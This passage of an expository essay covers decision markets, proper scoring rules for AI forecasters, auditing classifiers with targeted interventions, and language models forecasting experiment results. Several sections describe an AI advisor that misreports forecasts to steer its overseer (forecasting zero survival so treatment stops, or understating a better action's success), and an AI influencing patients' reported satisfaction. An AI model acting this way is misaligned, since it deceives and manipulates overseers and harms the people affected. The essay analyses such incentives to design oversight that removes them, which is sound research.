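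In Bailey's market, the price on the last day was correct because everyone had learned what kind of coin B was. Dynomight answered with a version in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that it closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer reveals coin B, so either is equally likely to happen first. A bet on B counts if the market closes first or if the organizer reveals that B always lands heads. The probability that it counts is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, and the probability that it wins is 0.59, so it should cost 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organizer will flip B instead of A and lose one percentage point in the chance of heads. The loss could be larger, because by the same calculation B would be priced above A's 60 cents even if it had only a 43 per cent chance of landing heads.

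Hanson accepts that both of Dynomight's prices are badly biased. He suggests that an organizer who doesn't know when to decide should open a market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B or wait. If the organizer can wait until B's nature is known, waiting gives heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.836, so the market would correctly recommend waiting.

Dynomight is right that a decision market doesn't generally measure effects, and that letting the price make the decision isn't enough to fix this. But the bias disappears, as Hanson says, if no relevant news can arrive between the price and the decision, so how much the flaw matters depends on how often organizations can prevent such news. Hanson thinks the bias is rare, but he supports this with diagrams that assume different relationships between the two share prices, not with a study of real decisions.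 The Manifold newsletter compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a danger that careful design can limit. It also argues that the coin market depended on artificial conditions, such as an announcement shortly before closing. But boards and governments often learn something important after asking for advice.

*Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* (2026) argues that a market can produce this bias without any outside news. Its example is a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would waste money, but traders might believe that such things win approval mainly in good times. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, with national welfare at 100 and 50, and the bull lowers welfare by 2. If the market approves the bull with probability 0.6 in good times and 0.4 in bad times, expected welfare is

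0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 − 2 = 78 if it approves

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 if it rejects

The prices favour the bull by 8 points, although it does harm.

This calculation assumes the 0.6 and 0.4 instead of deriving them from the traders' behaviour. If prices always favoured the bull, the market would approve it in both good and bad times, and approval would not be evidence about the economy. Approval could still be linked to good times if traders with private information pushed up its price when they knew times were good. But then most people would again have traded before the news arrived. So the example supports Hanson's account of when the bias occurs, but makes it harder to believe that an organization can easily prevent it.

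There is little evidence from practice. The same essay cites markets at Ford in which employees bet on whether customers would like a proposed feature if the company tested it. Low and mid-range prices were far too optimistic, which the essay attributes to selection bias. But traders who estimate P(y | a) correctly should be right on average about the features the company does test, so selection bias alone wouldn't cause that error. Ford may also have refunded some of the bets that the analysis counted as losses. On Manifold, traders used decision markets to choose their moves in a rock-paper-scissors match and won 4–3, but random moves would also win such a match about half the time.

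### Forecasts that change what happens

An overseer with one AI forecaster can pay it using a proper scoring rule, which gives the forecaster its highest expected payment when it reports the probabilities it actually believes. One such rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecast that gave the outcome a probability of 1 scores 0, and all others score less. If the true chance of rain is 70 per cent, a forecaster that says 70 per cent has an expected score of −0.61, and one that says 90 per cent has an expected score of −0.76.

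This works for rain because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) is about performative prediction, in which a forecast influences the event it describes. As in the Lucas critique, people respond to what they expect. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of surviving with treatment, and doctors stop treating anyone whose forecast chance is below 10 per cent. An advisor that honestly forecasts 50 per cent has an expected score of −0.69. If it forecasts zero instead, the doctors stop treatment, the patient dies and the advisor gets a perfect score.

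An AI trained only on old records gets no direct reward for this, because its forecasts can't change what has already happened. But Hudson lists several ways the behaviour could still develop. For example, the AI might learn to search for whichever forecast will score best, or developers might keep the systems that are most accurate in use.

The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one if treatment continues and one if it stops. If the forecasts affect the patient only through the doctors' choice, they can't change either probability. But they can still influence which forecast the hospital gets to check.

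Hudson explains this with an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Action 1 succeeds half the time and action 2 succeeds a quarter of the time. The overseer always takes the action with the higher forecast and pays the advisor by the logarithmic score for that action. If the advisor is honest, the overseer takes action 1, and the advisor expects

0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5 = −0.69

If the advisor falsely says that action 1 succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the overseer takes action 2, and the advisor expects

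0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.56

The lie makes the advisor better off and halves the overseer's chance of success. The overseer never takes action 1, so nothing exposes the lie, and the advisor's forecasts for action 2 are perfectly accurate. The advisor has no motive to lie if the better action is also the more predictable one. For example, if action 1 succeeded 90 per cent of the time, an honest advisor would earn −0.33.

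Othman and Sandholm proved that an overseer who always takes the action with the best forecast cannot fix this with any symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) gives a general theory of such payments that helps to explain why. For any fixed report, the advisor's expected payment is a straight line when plotted against the true probability. If the rule is strictly proper, meaning that honesty always pays best, the honest advisor's expected payment is the highest of these lines at each point, so its graph curves upwards. With two outcomes, the graph for any symmetric rule of this kind is lowest at 50 per cent, so an honest advisor earns least when the action's result is hardest to predict.

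### Leaving the decision partly to chance

Confounded prices and lies about rejected actions are different problems, but randomization can solve both. If a coin toss decided the American election, Kim's survival could not affect who won, and traders would price an attack at 2/7 under either candidate. Either candidate could also win, so every forecast would have some chance of being tested.

The overseer doesn't have to choose entirely at random. In Dynomight's coin market, suppose the organizer flips the higher-priced coin 90 per cent of the time and the other coin 10 per cent of the time. This alone does little good. A contract on B bought before the announcement is now worth

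0.59 × 0.9 / (0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.1) = 0.93

because most of the bets on a tails-only coin still get cancelled. But the organizer can also divide each profit or loss by the probability of flipping the coin. Someone who buys B at price x then expects

0.59 × 0.9 × (1 − x)/0.9 − 0.41 × 0.1 × x/0.1 = 0.59 − x

and the fair price is exactly 59 cents. Dynomight calls this bet re-weighting, and also describes an alternative. The organizer rolls a twenty-sided die, refunds all bets on any number from 1 to 19, and then decides however they like. On a 20, the bets count and a coin toss makes the decision. Neither method contradicts the impossibility argument, which assumes that the organizer never takes the lower-priced action.

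Hanson proposes a less demanding form in which a government randomly rejects 5 per cent of the policies it would otherwise have adopted. To measure the effect of rejection, the market would have to count only these random rejections, because ordinary rejections still depend on what the government knows. Hanson acknowledges that the price conditional on adoption could still be biased.

The essay on the bronze bull objects that random decisions on this scale change prices very little. This is true for unweighted bets, because deciding 5 per cent of cases by coin toss would reduce the bull's apparent advantage only from 8 points to 7.5. The essay also argues that even if bets count only after a coin toss, using the prices for other decisions will make the prices conditional again. That doesn't follow, because the market refunds the bets on those other decisions.

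Its warning about manipulation is more serious. Suppose a government chooses between two firms by coin toss 1 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the contract to the higher-priced firm 80 per cent of the time. The worse firm can bid up its own price, which wins it the contract with probability 0.792, and it loses its bets with probability only 0.005. It could therefore afford to risk up to 158 times the value of the contract. Honest traders would rarely earn anything by betting against it. Multiplying the stakes by 200 would remove the firm's advantage, but someone would have to guarantee payments 200 times as large. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves the risk from the market's creator to a third party.

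An overseer can use the same weighting to pay a single AI forecaster. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) gives the general form. If the overseer takes action a with probability Φ(a), the payment is

s(pₐ, o) / Φ(a)

where s is a strictly proper score, pₐ is the forecast for action a and o is the outcome. Averaging over the overseer's random choice cancels Φ(a), so the advisor's expected payment is the sum of its expected scores for all the actions. The advisor can no longer gain by influencing the choice, and loses by misreporting any forecast.

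Suppose the overseer in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the action with the better forecast 99 per cent of the time and the other action 1 per cent of the time. An honest advisor now expects a score of about −1.26, the sum of −0.69 and −0.56 before rounding. Claiming that action 1 succeeds 20 per cent of the time lowers this to −1.48. The overseer's success rate falls by only a quarter of a percentage point, but the payments vary widely, because the overseer multiplies the score by 100 when it takes the 1 per cent action. An honest advisor usually scores −0.70, but scores −139 whenever the overseer takes action 2 and it succeeds. An AI learning from such scores needs a lot of data. If the overseer takes an action once in a million decisions, the AI needs about a million decisions to see one example of it.

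Chen, Kash, Ruberry and a fourth co-author show that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the decision maker has some chance of taking each one. A hospital that wanted an honest forecast for a treatment it believed deadly would sometimes have to give patients that treatment. Hudson doubts that people can commit to choosing this way, or that they always know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

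### Paying for results

An overseer who won't randomize can pay for success instead of accuracy. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed letting the advisor choose the action and paying it in proportion to the value of the result. At $1 for each success, the advisor earns an average of 50 cents from action 1 and 25 cents from action 2. Chen and colleagues also show that, for a broad class of preferences, an overseer can give a single expert a reason to recommend the action the overseer would prefer.

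If the goal is simple, the overseer can also get a forecast. The overseer can pay 2p − p² after a success and −p² after a failure, where p is the forecast for the chosen action. If the true probability is q, the advisor's expected payment is 2pq − p², which peaks at q² when p = q. An honest advisor expects 0.25 from action 1 and 0.06 from action 2, so its expected payment is higher when the overseer takes the better action. Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't rule out this payment rule because the rule isn't symmetric, since it pays more for likely successes than for likely failures.

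The overseer must be able to say in advance how valuable every outcome is, which is easy for one patient's survival and very hard for an economic reform. Hudson adds that an AI rewarded for results might change what the overseer values, or how honestly the overseer reports it. An AI rewarded for patients' reported satisfaction could learn to influence their answers instead of curing them.

An advisor paid for accuracy may still care which action the overseer takes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park unless rain is likely, in which case she will book a banquet hall owned by the weather forecaster's relative. If she subtracts the forecaster's private benefit from the payment whenever she books the hall, the forecaster's total reward is an ordinary proper score, so an honest forecast maximizes the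 expected reward.

To do this, the mayor has to know how large the benefit is. Suppose she pays −(r − x)², where r is the forecast chance of rain and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Misstating the probability by d costs the forecaster d² on average. If the mayor underestimates the forecaster's benefit by 0.01, he can profit by shifting his forecast by up to ten percentage points when that would change her decision. Larger payments would make lying less attractive. The mayor sees the weather whichever place she chooses, but an overseer choosing between treatments doesn't see what the other treatment would have done.

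### Rival forecasters

Hudson's own remedy uses at least two advisors and pays each one its score minus the average score of the others. The payments always add up to zero. If an advisor steers the overseer towards a more predictable action, an honest rival gains just as much from the predictability, so the advisor gets no advantage. (Debate between AI systems also relies on competition, but there a judge decides who wins.)

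The overseer's decision rule matters too. In Hudson's main version, the overseer believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each action and takes the action that then looks best. Suppose both advisors say that action 1 succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The overseer takes action 2 and both advisors score zero. If either advisor switched to the true figure of 50 per cent, the overseer would take action 1 and that advisor could expect to beat the other by 0.22. An advisor who exaggerates can expect to lose to an honest rival. If it says that action 2 succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the overseer will take action 2, and the rival can expect to win by 0.25.

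The table compares the advisor's expected payment under each scheme in Othman and Sandholm's example. Under every scheme, the lie is to report 20 per cent for action 1. The rival in the last row is honest.

| Payment | Honest | Lying |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Score divided by the action's probability, with a 99 to 1 choice | −1.26 | −1.48 |
| $1 for each success | 0.50 | 0.25 |
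| Score minus the rival's score | 0 | −0.22 |

Hudson proves that with this zero-sum payment and decision rule, the overseer takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no advisor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. All the advisors also tell the truth about that action. Another theorem shows that any symmetric payment with this guarantee must be zero-sum. Developers therefore can't expect that training an AI for ordinary accuracy will happen to make it honest about actions.

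Advisors have little incentive to be honest about other actions, since lying about them usually brings neither gain nor loss. Extreme lies carry some risk. If one advisor said that action 2 succeeds 5 per cent of the time, its rival could claim slightly more than 50 per cent, get the overseer to take action 2 and still expect the better score. But the rival could not gain this way against a forecast between about 8 and 50 per cent, even though the true rate is 25. If the overseer learned that action 1 was unavailable, it could not rely on the advisors' forecasts for action 2.

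Hudson offers two ways to strengthen the incentive. First, the overseer could take an action on which the advisors disagree, or the best action if they agree on all of them. If all the advisors know the truth, honesty about every action is then strictly best for them. But with even slight errors in their forecasts, they would disagree about almost everything, and the overseer would choose without regard to what it wants. Second, the overseer could randomize only among actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Under certain conditions on the decision rule, the advisors then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those actions, and the overseer never has to risk a catastrophic one.

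The advisors also need precise questions. If someone asks only which restaurant they will like, the forecast can still influence which dish they order. Describing each action in full produces a huge number of options, but the overseer can repeatedly split them into two groups and ask which group to keep. Ten rounds are enough for about a thousand options, and Hudson proves that this process preserves the incentives.

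Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and the training directly rewarded models for any influence their forecasts had on the choice of action. With ordinary training, the models became more accurate about the actions the simulated overseer took, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the overseer's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and did so fastest when the competing forecasts differed. These results show that the method can work when the incentive to manipulate is strong, but the simulation is far simpler than a hospital or an economy.

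The theorems assume that all the advisors know the true probabilities, so they don't cover advisors who honestly disagree. Suppose both advisors believe that treatment Y works for 45 per cent of patients. One believes that treatment X works for 40 per cent and the other believes it works for 20 per cent, and neither persuades the other. If both report honestly, the overseer chooses Y and both score zero. But if the first advisor claims 46 per cent for X, the overseer chooses X, which both advisors consider worse, and the first advisor can expect to beat its rival by about 0.10.

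Averaging the two forecasts for each treatment would prevent this lie, because the first advisor would have to claim more than 70 per cent for X to get it chosen, and would then expect to lose. Hudson proves that averaging also works for two advisors who know the truth, if the overseer's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. In the simulation, zero-sum training worked even though the competing models sometimes disagreed, but Hudson identifies differences in information as the main unsolved theoretical problem.

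Competition between advisors doesn't remove confounding either. Hudson's overseer chooses using only the forecasts. If doctors also avoid a treatment whenever a patient looks frail, and the advisors don't know who looks frail, the most accurate forecast for that treatment will describe the healthier patients who receive it. Both advisors can then agree on P(y | a), and have an incentive to report it honestly, while P(y | do(a)) is much lower. To prevent this, the doctors would have to tell the advisors which patients look frail before asking for forecasts, or assign the treatment at random.

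## Image classifiers with the same test score

An overseer who sometimes acts at random will eventually test every forecast, but will waste many tests on actions the advisors agree about. Looking for actions they disagree about takes fewer tests. Image classifiers are convenient for studying how to find such actions, because researchers can edit a picture, show it to a neural network and see how the network classifies it almost at once. They can then try every other permitted edit to check their conclusions.

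### Networks that differ only in a random seed

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out images that resemble the training images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The model a developer gets may then depend on chance, and the models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

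D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. On held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged images.

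Retraining a network with new seeds doesn't reveal faults that every copy shares. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so any network that fitted those pictures as well as possible would use them.

Much simpler models can be underspecified too. In a standard model of an epidemic, β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D a day, so early case counts can determine only that difference, not β or D separately. Suppose one advisor fits the counts with β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both get a growth rate of 0.2. But the first advisor predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts under 5 per cent.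 If a policy halved transmission, infections would keep growing at 0.05 a day in the first advisor's model but shrink at 0.15 a day in the second's. A doctor could help settle the dispute by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

Seeds also matter in language models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on statements about cities, such as the distances between them. The models differed only in their seeds, and their initial scores all fell within a 5 per cent band. After the same further training on a new task, their accuracy on an unfamiliar version of that task ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Only 2 of the 15 models that later did best were among the 27 with the best initial scores, about as many as would be expected by chance.

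Larger models may be less sensitive to the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models trained from different seeds became more similar again late in training, while smaller ones never did. But the study compared the models' word-by-word predictions, and models that make similar predictions on ordinary text could still differ after further training or in a new setting.

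### Digits whose colour matches their size

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately ambiguous task. Each image contains three handwritten digits. The first is a pointer, which selects the left of the other two digits if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The correct label is "large" if the selected digit is at least 5, and "small" if it isn't. In the training images, digits of 5 or more are close to red and smaller digits are close to green. A network can therefore get every label right from the digits' shapes or from their colours alone.

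Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited one digit at a time, either changing its colour or swapping it for a digit of the other size. On 26 per cent of the edits, the networks disagreed with the labels based on shape. A rule that reads only colour disagrees with those labels on almost exactly the same share, so the networks had evidently learned to read colour. (The share isn't higher because many edits don't affect the answer under either rule, for instance when they alter a digit that the pointer doesn't select.)

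Networks trained on 1,000 images did no worse on the edits than those trained on 60,000. More images did help once the pattern had exceptions. When one digit in a hundred had a random colour, disagreement fell from 26 per cent with 1,000 images to 13 per cent with 60,000. When one digit in ten had a random colour, disagreement fell to 3 per cent. Developers who can't run experiments may therefore learn more from a few exceptions than from a much larger collection of typical cases.

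### Choosing which edits to try

Khanzadeh and colleagues call their procedure interventional separation selection. The overseer gives each possible intervention a cost, sets a limit on the cost of any single intervention, and then works through five steps:

1. List every candidate model that fits the records.
2. Look for a separating intervention within the limit, meaning one about whose result at least two candidates make different predictions. If there are several, choose the cheapest.
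3. Carry it out on the real system.
4. Discard every candidate that predicted a different result.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no intervention within the limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

In a small example, a network receives an image of one large red digit and outputs "large". Three candidates could explain this output. The overseer can recolour the digit green at a cost of 1, or replace it with a small red digit at a cost of 2.

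| Candidate | Large red digit (observed) | Recolour it green | Replace it with a small red digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads shape | large | large | small |
| Reads colour | large | small | large |
| Requires both large and red | large | small | small |

Recolouring takes the least effort of the separating interventions, so the overseer tries it first. If the network still outputs "large", only the shape candidate remains and the search ends. If it outputs "small", the other two candidates remain, and they predict different results for the replacement. With an effort limit of 2, the overseer makes the replacement and is left with one candidate. With a limit of 1, the overseer has to stop with two, knowing only how the network responds to recolouring.

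An overseer who never intervenes has to make the same predictions whichever candidate is true. The shape and colour candidates disagree about both interventions, so any prediction about either intervention will be wrong under one of these candidates. The best compromise is to predict "small" both times, which gives one wrong prediction whether the network reads shape or colour.

Theorem 1 generalizes this. If two models fit the records but disagree about a share d of the permitted interventions, any method that uses only the records will be wrong, on average, about at least d/2 of the permitted interventions under at least one of the models. Khanzadeh and colleagues call d/2 the observational floor. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that records leave some causal questions open, and the floor measures how many wrong answers can result. In a simplified version of the digit task, where each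 digit is pure red or pure green, the floor is 36 per cent for edits that change one or two features.

Theorem 2 concerns what an overseer knows when the search stops. If the true model was on the original list, step 4 never removes it. When the search stops because no disagreement remains, the true model is among the survivors, so all the survivors predict correctly what every intervention within the limit would do. This is a certificate of agreement, and it includes interventions that nobody has carried out. The overseer can check that no disagreement remains by comparing the survivors with one another, without knowing which is true. (In the hospital with the medical AI, two internal models still disagreed about patients on the second drug, so no such certificate was possible.)

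Scientists have long chosen experiments this way. In *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, Box and Hill (1967) proposed a sequential procedure for choosing experiments when theory suggests several mechanisms for the same phenomenon. It favours the experiment expected to give the most Shannon information about which model is right. Khanzadeh and colleagues tried a similar rule on the simplified digits, and it cost the same as choosing the cheapest separating edit. Modern methods of this kind usually stop when the budget runs out, however, so the remaining models may still disagree.

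### How much a certificate costs

Each round removes at least one candidate, so n candidates take at most n − 1 interventions. With yes-or-no results, k interventions can produce at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers. If the candidates fall into C groups that disagree somewhere within the limit, any method therefore needs at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case, rounded up. Three candidates, for example, need two interventions. The simplified digit task has 64 candidates, and with up to two changes per edit, the procedure never needed more than six edits, the fewest that any method can guarantee.

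The overseer must also rule out the rival that takes the most feature changes to distinguish from the true model. In the small example, if the network reads colour, only the replacement, which changes two features, can rule out the candidate that requires both. No method can therefore certify the result with fewer than two changes. The procedure makes three because it tries recolouring first, while an overseer who began with the replacement would have needed only two. On the simplified digits, the procedure changed 8.6 features per image on average. Someone who already knew the true model and only had to prove it would have needed 7.0, and someone choosing edits at random would have needed 25.9.

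Choosing experiments well helps less when each one can rule out only one candidate. 64 candidates could then take 63 experiments, however the overseer chooses them. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) simulated a more favourable case, with four variables in a row joined by three arrows of unknown direction, which gives eight candidates. Choosing the experiment for which the candidates' predictions differed most identified the right candidate after 1.5 experiments on average, versus 2.24 for random choice. But four of the eight candidates have two arrows pointing into the same variable, which leaves that variable's neighbours independent, so observational data alone could have distinguished these four from the others.

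Finding the lowest-cost separating intervention can be hard for a computer even with only two candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists within a given cost is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly check a proposed intervention, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They build two models that are identical except for the last variable, which is 1 in the first model whenever a logical formula is true and always 0 in the second. To separate the models, the overseer has to find settings that make the formula true, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

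The search becomes manageable if each intervention may change only a few variables. A hundred yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, but a computer can try all 166,750 ways to change three or fewer of them.

### Auditing the networks

For the main experiment, Khanzadeh and colleagues used networks with a simpler internal structure. A separate part of the network converts each digit into a single number. The sign of the pointer's number determines whether the left or the right number reaches the output. The auditor knows this structure, but not how each number depends on shape and colour. Since the numbers can take any value from −1 to 1, there are infinitely many candidates, and the program searches all of them at once for disagreement. It counts two candidates as agreeing if their output probabilities differ by no more than 0.05.

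The size of an edit is how far it moves a digit's colour on a scale from 0 (green) to 1 (red). With a size limit of 0.5, each image had about 210 permitted edits. The procedure needed 13.6 of them on average, with a total size of 4.0, to certify how a network would respond to all 210. Choosing edits at random until no disagreement remained took a total size of 33.9. To check the certificates, Khanzadeh and colleagues ran every permitted edit. The candidates included the true model for 96 per cent of the images. All 1,728 certificates for those images were correct, across several size limits and ways of choosing edits.

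The limit of 0.5 excludes the most revealing edits, such as turning a fully red digit green or swapping a digit, which costs 1. For networks that read colour, a shape-based model was wrong about 6 per cent of the edits within this limit, but about 32 per cent of those costing up to 1. Certifying the wider range took 37.6 edits per image, at a total cost of 22. An overseer who chooses a low limit to save money may get a certificate that is correct but covers only changes too small to matter.

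### When the true model is missing

Suppose the network in the small example answers "large" if a digit is either large or red, a rule that none of the three candidates describes. It still answers "large" after the recolouring, so the overseer keeps the shape candidate and stops. But the network would also answer "large" to a small red digit, where the shape candidate predicts "small". The overseer has certified a false model, and never tried the replacement because no remaining candidate predicted a different result.

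Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks with a similar flaw. One part of each network turns the pointer digit into a number as before, but the output depends on a second reading of the pointer instead. All the candidates assume that the output depends on the first number. When the auditor could only edit images, the certificates were still correct, because the candidates could describe how the networks responded to edits. When the auditor could also set the first number directly, 97 per cent of runs with a cost limit of 1 ended in a false certificate. The candidates all made the same prediction about the effect of setting that number, so the procedure did not test it.

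The remedy is to test some predictions on which all the surviving models agree. Twenty random interventions exposed 69 per cent of the false certificates. Choosing interventions at random from the start exposed the flaw in 97 per cent of runs, but took three times as much testing as the selective procedure.

The number of checks an overseer needs depends on how often the survivors are wrong. If they are wrong about 5 per cent of the permitted interventions, 20 random checks have a 64 per cent chance of finding an error, and 60 have a 95 per cent chance. If they are wrong about one in a thousand, the overseer needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95 per cent chance. Passing the checks therefore makes frequent errors unlikely, but the survivors could still be wrong about the one action the overseer wants to take.

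Statisticians had recognized that the best of several models may still be a bad one. *Discrimination and Criticism of Single-Response Models* (Henson, Box and Stewart, 1996) gives formulas for judging whether a model is adequate as well as how probable it is. A set of candidates with no good model can also lead to a poor choice of experiment. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), an experiment that looks highly informative under a wrong model may provide much less information than expected.

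### Rival advisors on policy

A government's two AI advisors may both be wrong, and agreement between them is weak evidence that they have considered every possibility. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models wrote programs from instructions with important details missing. On between 50.3 and 73.0 per cent of the tasks in one set, depending on the model and the version of the tasks, a model's ten programs all behaved alike. Comparing those programs would not have revealed that the instructions were incomplete. Advisors trained on the same economic history may likewise share a mistake, so the government should spend part of its budget on testing a claim on which they agree.

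Policy results also vary by chance, so one surprising outcome can't refute an advisor the way one edited picture can. Suppose the advisors disagree about whether a training programme would get 60 or 50 per cent of its participants into work. With about 270 participants, the government could choose between them with a 5 per cent chance of error, whichever is right. If the predictions were 55 and 50 per cent, it would need about 1,080, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. Noise in the original records can also make the true model fit slightly worse than a false one, so Khanzadeh and colleagues keep every candidate that fits nearly as well as the best. The certificate then holds with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent.

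When results are noisy, changing the weight given to each model usually makes more sense than discarding models. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service adopted this approach for regulating duck hunting in 1995, using several models of the mallard population and a method for updating their weights. If most of the ducks that hunters shoot would have died that year anyway in one model, but hunting adds to the deaths in another, the population after each season is evidence about which model is closer to the truth. The agency's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting Season* shows that it still uses the approach. Duck hunting suits the approach well because the agency sets new rules every year and can correct a moderate mistake.

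When experiments are expensive, Eslami suggests subtracting a cost penalty from the disagreement an experiment is expected to reveal. Some false models will then survive because refuting them isn't worth the money. This is often reasonable, since an overseer choosing between two policies can stop testing once the same policy is best under every surviving model. A certificate requires agreement about every permitted intervention, which is more than the overseer needs to make that choice.

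Irreversible actions are harder to test. Every edit in the digit experiments started from the same original picture, but a government can't restore the economy after each test. If it raises a tax and some factories close, cutting the tax again may not reopen them, and the next experiment begins in a different economy. Trying policies in a few randomly chosen towns avoids part of this problem if the effects stay local. Town trials wouldn't help the central bank choose between its two models, though, because all the towns share one money supply.

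Safe experiments can sometimes show what a dangerous action would do. In the small example, if the network still outputs "large" after recolouring, only the shape candidate remains, and the overseer can predict the result of the replacement without making it. Tests of modest tax changes might also rule out every model in which a drastic change would be harmless. But this works only if the true model was among the candidates, and further tests of modest changes may never reveal that it wasn't.

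## Language models that forecast the results of experiments

An overseer who can't run the experiment they need can still test an advisor on experiments that other people are running. A forecast of the difference between the groups in a randomized trial is an interventional claim. If the advisor makes the forecast before the result is public, the overseer can score it afterwards, much as LaLonde scored statistical methods against a finished experiment.

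Most of the advisors tested this way are language models, which learn by predicting text. That text includes many published results, so a model may repeat a result from that text instead of forecasting it. Researchers call this leakage, and a fair test has to exclude it.

### Survey experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, to forecast the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The researchers prompted it to answer each survey as various Americans would after reading different versions of the material, and took the difference between the average answers for each version as the forecast. Across 476 effects, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

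The version published in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), reports that correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. Correlations were lower for a second set of 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), but pooled expert forecasts did only about as well as the model on that set.

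GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects, an error that correlation doesn't measure. Suppose three kinds of reminder raise vaccination by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model forecasts 2, 4 and 6. The forecasts correlate perfectly with the true effects, but a clinic willing to pay for any reminder that raises vaccination by at least 3 points would buy the second and third, when only the third raises it that much.

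Other early tests mostly measured whether a model ranked effects correctly or got their direction right. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results of one large experiment, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. In neuroscience, The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that models chose the right outcome 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscientists. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested forecasts of 276 field experiments in economics. *The AI interviewer* gives the accuracy of those forecasts as about 78 per cent and lists complex social issues among the harder cases.

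The direction of a treatment's effect is often easy to guess, because researchers tend to test treatments they expect to work. A forecaster who always predicted success would get many directions right but would not help anyone choose between programmes.

### Economics trials published after training

Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) is the most careful test so far of how well language models forecast effect sizes. Economists often register the plan of a trial before they have its results. Vivalt collected plans whose results first became public in 2026, and AI systems that hadn't seen the results turned the plans into numerical questions. Six models without internet access then forecast the effects. Vivalt discarded questions that didn't match a reported result closely enough, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

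To exclude leakage, Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after the model's training text ended, and searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports. Vivalt also asked the models whether they recalled any of the results. They reported recalling none from the papers in the study, but some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded for earlier disclosure, which suggests that the question can detect leakage.

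The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

These errors are small partly because the effects were small. Always predicting zero gave a mean squared error of 0.040, so a typical effect was about 0.20 standard deviations. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, so its typical error was about 0.15 standard deviations. That is clearly better than always predicting zero, but large compared with most of the effects.

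Some of that error isn't the model's fault. A trial's reported effect τ̂ differs from the true effect τ by chance, so even a perfect forecast f would miss it. The expected squared error is

E[(f − τ̂)²] = (f − τ)² + SE²

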